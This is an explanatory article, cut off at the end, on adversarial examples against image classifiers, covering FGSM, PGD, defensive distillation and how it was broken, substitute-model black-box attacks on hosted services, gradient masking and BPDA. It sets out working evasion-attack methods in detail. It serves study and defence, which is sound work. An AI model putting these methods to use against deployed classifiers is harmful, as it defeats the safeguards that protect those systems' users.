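# Adversarial examples against models with masked gradients, black-box access or non-differentiable layers

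## Adversarial examples and what an attacker needs to find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered a set of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one an ostrich, though to a person the altered photographs look like the originals. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied the same problem in computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, where the aim was to get a malicious PDF file past a detector. Security researchers call this an evasion attack. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses both terms in its taxonomy, where an attacker carries out an evasion attack by feeding adversarial examples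 to a deployed model.

The usual way to find an adversarial example is to compute the model's gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error the most. Many proposed defenses deny the attacker this gradient by keeping the model secret, inserting a processing step that has no derivative, or randomizing the computation. The standard attacks then fail, but the model can still be open to attack, and these defenses have seldom held up for long. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers had quickly broken most published defenses.

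### The definition

Carlini and colleagues call a changed input $x'$ an adversarial example if its distance from the original input $x$ is at most a small number $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, and the model assigns $x'$ to a class other than the correct class $y$. The attacker chooses the wrong class beforehand in a targeted attack and accepts any wrong class in an untargeted one.

An attacker's budget depends on how distance is measured, and work on images mostly uses two norms. The infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. If values are scaled from 0 to 1, an infinity-norm budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value at once by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The 2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an attacker with a 2-norm budget may spread the change thinly or concentrate it on a few pixels. Images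 in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, have 32 by 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 values. Changing each value by 8/255 gives a 2-norm distance of about 1.74.

The budget must also be small enough that the correct answer stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, even though an attacker who may shift each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. Norms are a convenience, and real attackers may have no reason to respect them. A malware writer, for example, does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still runs. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm bounds match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails inside a small bound will almost certainly fail against an attacker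 with more freedom.

Finding an adversarial example then becomes an optimization problem. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, the quantity that training drives down; for classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The attacker leaves the weights $\theta$ alone and looks for the input within the budget that drives the loss up:

$$\max_{x':\ \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)$$

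The attacker works with the loss because it normally changes smoothly, so a search can follow it upward, while the predicted class changes only in jumps. The loss does not fully determine whether the answer is wrong. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 (the logarithm of 10) guarantees a wrong answer and a loss below 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) guarantees a right one. Between those values, the result depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability. Szegedy and colleagues had instead posed the problem as a search for the smallest 2-norm change that produces a chosen class, which they could solve only approximately, with a general-purpose optimizer.

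### Following the gradient

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for each input value, how fast the loss changes when that value alone changes. Backpropagation computes it with the chain rule, by starting at the output and multiplying together the derivatives of successive layers until it reaches the input. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights. Biggio and colleagues write the result out for a small network with one hidden layer and output $g$:

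$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k(1-\delta_k)\,v_{ki}$$

Here $v_{ki}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $k$, $\delta_k$ is that unit's output, and $w_k$ is the weight from the unit to the final output. The factors $g(1-g)$ and $\delta_k(1-\delta_k)$ are the slopes of the S-shaped functions that the network applies at each stage. One backward pass computes all 3,072 derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image. Each path through the network contributes a product of weights and slopes. If a unit is on the flat part of its curve, its slope is close to zero and so is the product for any path through it, even where a larger change to the input would still change the output. If a layer has no derivative, the product can't be computed.

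Why should tiny changes matter so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a linear model, whose score is $w\cdot x + b$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ moves the score by $w\cdot\eta$. Under an infinity-norm budget the attacker does best to move every input by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by $\epsilon$ times the number of inputs times the mean absolute weight. With 3,072 inputs, a budget of 8/255 and a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the shift is

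$$3072 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \approx 0.96$$

Suppose the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function. For an image with a score of 0.9, the model gives the correct class a probability of 71%. The attack lowers the score to about −0.06 and the probability to 48%, which flips the label.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each input moves up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than when the directions are chosen to add up. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar contrast with handwritten digits. 51% were still classified correctly under random noise so heavy that they were hardly readable, but none were under optimized changes about one sixteenth that size.

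For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues pretend that the loss is linear near $x$ and put the gradient in the place of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Under a 2-norm budget, the attacker instead divides the gradient by its 2-norm and multiplies by $\epsilon$. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes this variant alongside the original. FGSM is exact for logistic regression because no other change within its budget increases the loss more. One such model, which distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised it to 99%.

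For deep networks, linearity is an approximation, and perhaps a worse one than its success suggests. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random directions, which counts against linearity as the full explanation of adversarial examples. The slope at $x$ may therefore also be a poor guide a short distance away.

The remedy is to take small steps and compute the gradient afresh at each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats

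$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the point back to the nearest allowed input. For the infinity norm that is simple: clip each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original, and to the valid range from 0 to 1. Biggio and colleagues had already used a scheme of this kind, stepping along the gradient and projecting back whenever the point strayed too far.

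Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point within the budget. To test how much the starting point matters, they ran it from 100,000 such points for each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence is limited to the networks they examined, and implementation details can make even a sound method stall. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that clipping after each step interferes with optimizers that use momentum, and that moving the clipping inside the objective function can leave the search stuck in a flat region.

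### What each level of access leaves

FGSM and PGD require the weights. An attacker with less has to replace the gradient with something else.

| The attacker has | What the attacker can learn | What the search can use |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (white-box) | The loss and its gradient at any input | FGSM, PGD and their relatives |
| Output scores (black-box, score-based) | The loss at each input submitted | Differences in loss between nearby inputs, as an estimate of the slope |
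| The predicted label (black-box, label-only) | Which class each submitted input falls in | The position of the boundary between classes |
| No queries (black-box) | Nothing from the target itself | A substitute model, in the hope that its adversarial examples also fool the target |

The work an attack requires increases quickly down the table. An attacker who sees scores and estimates the gradient by changing one input value at a time needs 3,073 queries for a single step on a CIFAR-10 image, while an attacker with the weights needs one backward pass. If the attacker sees only labels, this method fails over most of the input space, because a small change almost never alters the label unless the input is already near a decision boundary. For attackers who use a substitute model, the data they have matters a lot. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production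 Systems* (2021) lists attacks that use the training data separately from attacks that use only reference data.

An attacker with white-box access knows the defense as well as the model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give the attacker everything except the random choices that a defense makes at test time, and the attacker still knows the distribution of those choices. The convention comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure when its design is public. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying. Fresh randomness qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to the model's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. A white-box attacker can do everything that an attacker with less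 access can, so a model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands weaker ones, but withstanding weaker attackers does not guarantee that it withstands white-box ones.

### Existence and search

Whether an adversarial example exists for a given model, image and budget depends only on the labels the model gives to inputs within that budget. An attack can fail to find an example that exists, and almost all the evidence about defenses concerns whether particular attacks succeed.

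Nobody can determine whether an adversarial example exists by checking every candidate. If each color value in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image can change by up to eight steps, the image can have $17^{3072}$ variants, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Random sampling helps little. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Verification methods can prove for some networks that no adversarial example exists near a given input, but without such a proof, a researcher has only failed searches as evidence.

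Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried, is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. If an attack fools a model on 30 images out of 100, those 30 certainly have adversarial examples, and the other 70 may or may not. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turn the gap into a definition. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss at the worst input within the budget, and $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ the average loss at the inputs that an attack $f$ actually finds. The model's obscurity to that attack is

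$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

It is never negative, and it is large when the model has many adversarial examples that $f$ misses.

A small change can raise obscurity without making a model safer. Replacing the earlier linear classifier's score with +1 where it is positive and −1 everywhere else leaves every image's label unchanged, so every adversarial example still works. But the new output is flat on both sides of the boundary. Its derivative there is zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image. Accuracy under FGSM therefore rises to the accuracy on clean images. A gradient is masked when it is of no use for finding adversarial examples, although they exist. (Athalye and colleagues call it obfuscated where the masking follows necessarily from the design of the defense.) An attacker who knows about the replacement can attack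 the original score instead.

Adversarial training is the natural comparison case, because it tries to change the labels themselves. The defender generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly, which Mądry and colleagues write as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, an attack approximates the inner maximum for the current weights, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss at the point the attack found. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical with FGSM, cutting one network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD, a stronger attack. Training against PGD worked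 better. At a budget of 8/255, their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. A network of the same design reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense a year later, found no sign of obfuscated gradients, and reported 47% accuracy under attack. They also found that training on infinity-norm examples gives only limited protection when the attacker's budget uses another norm.

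## 2013–2017: masked gradients and substitute models

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed defensive distillation, one of the best-known early defenses, which worked by making gradients vanish. The method retrains a network so that small changes to the input barely change its output. It left the network's design alone, reduced accuracy only slightly, and cut the success rate of one attack on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. Within a year, two researchers had found adversarial examples for distilled networks by rescaling a single quantity. Meanwhile, Papernot's group was using the gradients of one model to attack others whose gradients it could not compute.

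### Defensive distillation

The last layer of a classifier usually converts raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and a temperature $T$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

Ordinary networks use a temperature of $T=1$, and a higher temperature makes the class probabilities more equal. If the correct class's logit is 5 higher than each of nine others, its probability is 94% at $T=1$ but only about 10% at $T=100$.

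Distillation began as a way to compress a large network by training a small one on the large one's probabilities. Papernot and colleagues used two networks of the same size. They trained the first at a high temperature, recorded its probabilities for every training image, and trained the second on those probabilities at the same temperature. A badly written 7 might be labeled "60% a 7, 40% a 1". They argued that such soft labels keep the network from overfitting its training images. After training, they set the temperature back to 1.

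Their analysis rests on the derivative of the softmax, which can be written as

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{l\ne i} F_i F_l\,\frac{\partial (z_i - z_l)}{\partial x_j}$$

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes this smaller. But the deployed network runs at $T=1$, where the factor $1/T$ no longer reduces it. Papernot and colleagues supposed that the weights preserve the low sensitivity, but said this needed further formal analysis.

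Distillation at $T=100$ raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. The attack used to test the defense picks out the pixels with the most influence on a chosen class and changes up to 112 of them by a large amount. Distillation cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 87.89% to 5.11% across 900 combinations of image and target class, and it changed accuracy on clean images by less than 1.37 percentage points on either dataset tested.

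Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the small gradients to the size of the logits. Training at temperature $T$ divides the logits by $T$, so the network can only fit its labels by producing logits about $T$ times larger. They measured an average magnitude of 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits are no longer divided. In the example above, a lead of 5 becomes a lead of 500, and each wrong class gets a probability of about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. Every term in the derivative contains the probabilities of two different classes, at least one of which is now zero, so the gradient is zero too.

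Multiplying all the logits by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so the enlargement alters neither the labels nor the adversarial examples.

### The attacks on distillation

An attacker can repair the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before applying the softmax and computing the gradient of the result. Carlini and Wagner made this change to the attack that Papernot's group had used and simplified its rule for choosing pixels. At $T=100$, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong digit for 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average, under 5% of the image. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They concede that the comparison is unfair to distillation, because they had tuned the attack on distilled networks, but it shows no sign that distillation helped.

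Computing the gradient directly from the logits would also avoid the zeros, but the original attack still fails because it treats all changes in logits as equally important. If changing a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 but raises a very unlikely class's logit by 15, the attack doesn't change that pixel, even though the unlikely class would still have a probability near zero. Distillation magnifies all logit changes, including these irrelevant ones.

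The same two researchers then built stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For a target class $t$ and logits $Z$, they minimize the size of the change plus a constant times

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner difference is positive as long as some other class beats the target, and $\kappa$ sets how large a lead the target must have before this term stops affecting the search. The term does not use the softmax. Versions of this attack for three norms found adversarial examples for every image tested, on both distilled and ordinary networks. On networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, the older attack succeeded less often as temperature rose, but the distance the new 2-norm attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

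Distilled networks required somewhat larger changes. The mean 2-norm distance to a randomly chosen class rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on handwritten digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, but a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over an image still changes each value by less than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also stopped FGSM, the one-step attack. Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM kept failing even after they divided the logits by $T$, and said they could not explain why. Yet *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that simple targeted gradient attacks also get past distillation. The choice of loss may account for part of the difference. The gradient of the usual loss for class $c$ approaches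 0 as the probability of $c$ approaches 1. This weakens the gradient for untargeted attacks, which use the correct class, because a distilled network gives that class a probability of almost exactly 1. Targeted attacks use a class with a probability near 0, where the gradient stays large if the software computes the loss from the logits.

Papernot's group later revised defensive distillation to deal with its numerical instabilities, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*.

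### Attacking through a substitute

Dividing the logits by $T$ requires access to them. An attacker without that access can use transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues had noticed in 2013 when adversarial examples made for one network often fooled another. Early attacks of this kind needed a large labeled dataset to train the second network. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) removed that requirement. The attacker sees only the class that the target predicts, and proceeds as follows.

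1. The attacker collects a few seed inputs that look roughly like what the target expects, for example ten images of each digit.
2. The attacker chooses a design for the substitute from general knowledge of the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. The attacker submits every input collected so far to the target and records the labels.
4. The attacker trains the substitute on those labels.
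5. The attacker makes a new input from each old one by stepping in the direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest, then returns to step 3.
6. After several rounds, the attacker runs FGSM or a similar attack on the substitute and submits the results to the target.

The fifth step is Jacobian-based augmentation. The Jacobian $J_F$ is the table of derivatives of each of the substitute's outputs with respect to each input value. If $\tilde O(x)$ is the target's label for $x$, the set of inputs grows by the rule

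$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

with a step size $\lambda$ of 0.1. The new points probe the regions where the substitute's answer is most likely to change, which is where it most needs to agree with the target. When Papernot and colleagues chose the extra points with random noise instead, the substitutes learned nothing useful.

The rule doubles the number of inputs each round, so 100 seeds become $100\times 2^{10} = 102{,}400$ queries after ten rounds. To slow the growth, the attacker can let the set double for three rounds and afterwards extend only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round, a technique called reservoir sampling:

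$$100\times 2^3 + 400\times(10-3) = 3{,}600$$

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that substitutes trained this way were still good copies if the step also switched sign every few rounds. A neural-network substitute then matched 82.90% of another neural network's labels, compared with 78.01% for the original method with all its queries.

The first real-world target was MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on a customer's data without revealing the model. The researchers uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and after 36 hours had access to a model of unknown design that was 94.97% accurate. A substitute whose training began with 150 test images was only 81.20% accurate, but the MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it. A second substitute, whose training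 began with 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, was 67.00% accurate, and 78.72% of its adversarial examples transferred. Evidently, a substitute can be a poor classifier and still produce adversarial examples that fool the target.

Amazon and Google offered similar services. With a simple logistic regression as the substitute and 800 queries, the attack fooled Amazon's model on 96.19% of images and Google's on 88.94%. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was also a logistic regression, which made it an easy target for a substitute of the same type. Neural-network substitutes with 800 queries fooled Amazon's model on 87.44% of images and Google's on 84.50%.

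### Targets without gradients

The attacker differentiates only the substitute, so the target does not need a gradient. A nearest-neighbor classifier labels an image by looking up the most similar training images, and a decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about pixel values. Neither has a useful derivative. With both refinements, a neural-network substitute matched 82.46% of the nearest-neighbor model's labels but only 48.62% of the decision tree's. Without reservoir sampling, it matched 61.10% of the tree's labels. Logistic regression substitutes matched fewer labels, about 71% for nearest neighbors and between 34% and 42% for the tree.

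In a separate test, Papernot and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the full set of digits and tried adversarial examples made for each kind on all the others. The tree, though hard to copy, was the most vulnerable overall and misclassified 87.42% of the examples made for logistic regression. Neural networks were the least vulnerable, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the examples were made for. The comparison is not quite even, since the examples made for the tree used much smaller changes than the rest. A combination of five models that voted on each answer still misclassified up to 44.14% of the examples.

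All the success rates above depend on large budgets. The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google could change every pixel by 0.3, which is almost a third of the range from black to white and nearly ten times the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10. A person can still read the digits because the original images are almost pure black and white. Far fewer examples transferred at smaller budgets. Against a model that Papernot and colleagues trained locally, the rate fell from 85.22% at a budget of 0.5 to 22.35% at 0.25. The reported rates also include images that the target would have misclassified without the attack, about 8% in Amazon's case. On color photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign, between 64.24% and 69.03% of examples transferred at a budget of 0.3. Below that budget, traffic-sign examples transferred more often than digits did, probably because each image has almost four times as many values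 to change.

The substitute-model attack showed that keeping a model secret offers little protection on simple tasks when the attacker has a large budget. It provides less evidence about small budgets, or about the much larger hosted models that later attackers tried to fool with transferred examples. Attackers who see only labels can also do without a substitute, since later methods search with the labels directly.

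### The term "gradient masking" and a test for it

Papernot and colleagues used the substitute attack to define a class of defenses. They call a defense gradient masking if it produces a model without useful gradients, for example by replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbor classifier. Such a defense hides the directions in which the model is sensitive, but an attacker can still find them another way and use them.

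Papernot et al. tested the substitute-model attack on networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when computed on the distilled network itself, with full access to the weights, but succeeded at every temperature when computed on a substitute trained with access only to the network's labels. Distillation hardly changes those labels, and the substitute is trained in the ordinary way, so its gradients are intact. Carlini and Wagner got a similar result without querying the distilled network. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network and raised the confidence parameter $\kappa$, so that this network misclassified them with higher confidence. At $\kappa=40$, all of the examples also fooled the distilled network.

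If attacks using another model's gradient succeed more often than attacks using the attacked model's own gradient, the latter is misleading. Papernot and colleagues applied the same comparison to adversarial training with FGSM examples. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on handwritten digits.

| Budget in training | Budget in attack | FGSM on the target itself | FGSM on a substitute |
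|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

After adversarial training with perturbations of 0.15, the substitute attack does much better than the direct attack, as it does with distillation. After training at 0.3, it loses this advantage. Only 1.31% of the transferred examples succeed at an attack budget of 0.3, and the direct attack is stronger at 0.4. Papernot and colleagues concluded that making a model insensitive to tiny input changes only masks its gradient, while training against large changes stops the black-box attack.

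The target trained at 0.3 resisted this attack, but it is less clear whether it was robust in general. Both attacks in the table take a single step, and PGD, a multi-step attack, defeated the FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. Handwritten digits are also unusually easy to defend. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) notes that rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training, because a shift of 0.3 cannot move a black pixel past the halfway point.

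### Why adversarial examples transfer

If the gradients of two models had the same signs for an image, FGSM would make the same change for both. Papernot and colleagues conjectured that models with similar designs have strongly correlated gradient signs, and tested this by counting how often the signs for a substitute and its target were both positive at each pixel. If the signs were independent, that frequency should be close to the frequency of positive signs for the substitute multiplied by the frequency for the target. Their test statistic, which grows as the counts depart from independence, was 596 for a pair of random sign patterns and between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes. The signs agreed most often near the center of the image, where the digit is, and agreement increased during substitute training. Substitutes whose adversarial examples transferred less well had fewer pixels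 where the signs usually agreed.

A substitute can be useful to an attacker even if it agrees only modestly with the target. In the linear model from earlier, a perfect attack shifts the score by 0.96 and random changes shift it by about 0.017. If the substitute has the right sign for 60% of the inputs and the wrong sign for the other 40%, the wrong ones cancel two thirds of the right ones, which leaves a fifth of the full effect, or 0.19. That is eleven times what random changes achieve, but the attacker would need almost five times the budget to overturn a score of 0.9, which suggests why transfer attacks tend to need large budgets.

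Correlated signs describe how transfer works but don't explain why separately trained models agree. Papernot and colleagues offered their account as an intuition and left a formal treatment to others. Transfer also depends on how the attacker makes the examples. When Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary networks on separate halves of the digits, transfer rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at 20, so an example well inside the wrong class on one model is more likely to be in that class on another. Iterative attacks fool the source model more often than one-step attacks with the same budget, but their examples transfer less often. One plausible reason is that the extra steps exploit details of the source model that the target does not share.

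### One-step training that masks its own gradients

In defensive distillation, the gradient vanished for numerical reasons. Tramèr and colleagues found a case where training produced a large gradient that pointed the wrong way. They mainly studied an Inception v3 network, a standard classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs, which Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained with a one-step attack. That attack resembles FGSM but steps toward the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The network resisted one-step attacks, and Kurakin's group expected it to withstand black-box attacks too, because stronger iterative attacks seldom transferred between models.

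Adversarial training can produce masked gradients because the attack that generates the training examples uses the gradient of the model being trained. The loss on those examples can become small in two ways. The model can classify every input within the perturbation budget correctly, or its loss surface can curve so sharply around each training image that following the gradient there takes the attack to a harmless point. Both satisfy the training objective equally well, and nothing in ordinary training favors the first.

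Tramèr and colleagues found several signs of the second. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3 network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions (1 for identical, 0 for perpendicular) also fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The trained network's average gradient was larger than the ordinary network's, 0.17 against 0.10, so a check for vanishing gradients would not have detected the problem.

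Transferred attacks revealed the gradient masking. At a budget of 16/256, the one-step attack gave an error rate of 26.6% when computed on the defended network itself and 36.3% when computed on an undefended Inception v4 network and then transferred. Examples made on the defended network were also weaker against undefended ones. Training had made the network a poor source of adversarial examples rather than resistant to them.

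An attacker with the weights can do better still by first moving a short way at random. The randomized attack spends part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a random step and takes the gradient from there:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is random noise with an independent value for each pixel. With half the budget used for this random step, the version aimed at the least likely class raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. It computes only one gradient, but it beat an attack that computed two and started at the original image, which reached 58.3%. Near that image, a step in a random direction helped the attack more than a step along the network's gradient.

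Adding the random step to training did not solve the problem. A digit classifier trained on randomized one-step examples classified over 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% under twenty steps of PGD. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues instead took some of the training examples from other fixed, pretrained networks, so that the model being trained could no longer weaken the attack by distorting its own gradient. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, this cut the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, with an error rate of 20.2% on clean images. The resulting model ranked first of 70 entries in the first round of a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, where attackers could not query the defenses.

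Ensemble training made adversarial examples from other models less effective, but an attacker with the model's weights could still find many directly using the randomized and iterative attacks, which worked about as well as before. Tramèr and colleagues did not test attackers who query the model, but they point out that an attacker who receives its confidence scores could estimate the gradient from them and run the randomized attack.

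## 2018: attacking through non-differentiable layers

In the networks that Tramèr and colleagues studied, the gradient became unreliable during training. Other defenders deliberately added steps with no useful derivative and claimed robustness even against an attacker who had the weights. Athalye and colleagues tested such defenses in 2018 and broke most of them. Their main tool was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which uses the real layer in the forward pass and a differentiable approximation of it in the backward pass.

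### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues counted 13 papers on defenses accepted by the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. They excluded those with mathematical proofs of robustness and those that claimed only black-box security, which left nine. One of the nine described a way to detect adversarial examples and was not presented as a defense. They attacked each one using the dataset, norm and budget for which its designers had claimed robustness. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, they attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong class as a success. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 random images and aimed each at a randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing any misclassification. The attacks ran for between 100 and 10,000 steps.

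Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design necessarily masked the gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely, reducing their accuracy to 9% or less, and broke one partly. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below what the designers had claimed.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradient. A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because the defense contains a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable. A stochastic gradient depends on random choices made at test time, so a single sample misleads the attacker. A vanishing or exploding gradient arises when a defense runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in, because the chain rule then multiplies many derivatives together. Backward Pass Differentiable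 Approximation (BPDA) was designed for shattered gradients. Against random defenses, attackers instead average the gradient over the random choices, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

Athalye and colleagues write that one defense is no more robust than another just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Deriving BPDA

Many defenses with shattered gradients put a preprocessing step $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier. Write $\ell(u)$ for the classifier's loss on an input $u$, so that the loss of the defended model is $\ell(g(x))$. The chain rule gives

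$$\nabla_x\,\ell(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u \ell(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

where $J_g$ is the Jacobian of $g$. Backpropagation computes the second factor without difficulty, since the classifier is an ordinary network. The first factor is zero or undefined. But a preprocessing step has to leave clean images looking much as they did, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the derivative of a function that returns its input unchanged is the identity matrix. Putting that in place of $J_g$ leaves

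$$\nabla_x\,\ell(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u \ell(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker preprocesses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original image. Researchers had already used this technique, called the straight-through estimator, to train networks with step functions.

Suppose the preprocessing rounds each pixel to the nearest quarter, $g(x)=\mathrm{round}(4x)/4$, and the loss for one pixel is $3g(x)$. At $x=0.60$ the pixel rounds to 0.50. A small enough change doesn't alter the rounded value, so the true derivative is 0 and gives a gradient attack no direction in which to move the pixel. BPDA replaces the derivative of the rounding with 1, which makes the estimated gradient of the loss 3. Since this is positive, the attacker raises the pixel, here in steps of 0.01.

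| Steps taken | $x$ | $g(x)$ | Loss | True derivative | BPDA derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0 | 3 |

The loss stays the same for two steps, then jumps when the pixel crosses 0.625. With a budget of 0.02, the attacker could not have reached that point, and the rounding would actually have protected this pixel.

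If an image's pixel values are spread evenly, rounding them does not reduce the average change an attacker makes. Raising every pixel by 8/255, or about 0.031, pushes about one in eight over a rounding threshold. Each of those jumps by 0.25, eight times the original change, so the average change after rounding is still 0.031. The rounding function has a slope of 0 almost everywhere, but its average slope is 1, the same as the identity function's.

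In its general form, BPDA applies to a layer anywhere in the network. The attacker finds a differentiable function that approximates the layer, runs the real layer on the forward pass, and uses the approximation's derivative on the backward pass. This makes each step slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps. The method also works on differentiable layers if the approximation's derivative is more useful than the layer's own.

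### Where the stand-in belongs, and when it fails

A simpler attack would replace the layer with its stand-in on both the forward and backward passes and target the resulting smooth network. Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective against one defense and ineffective against another.

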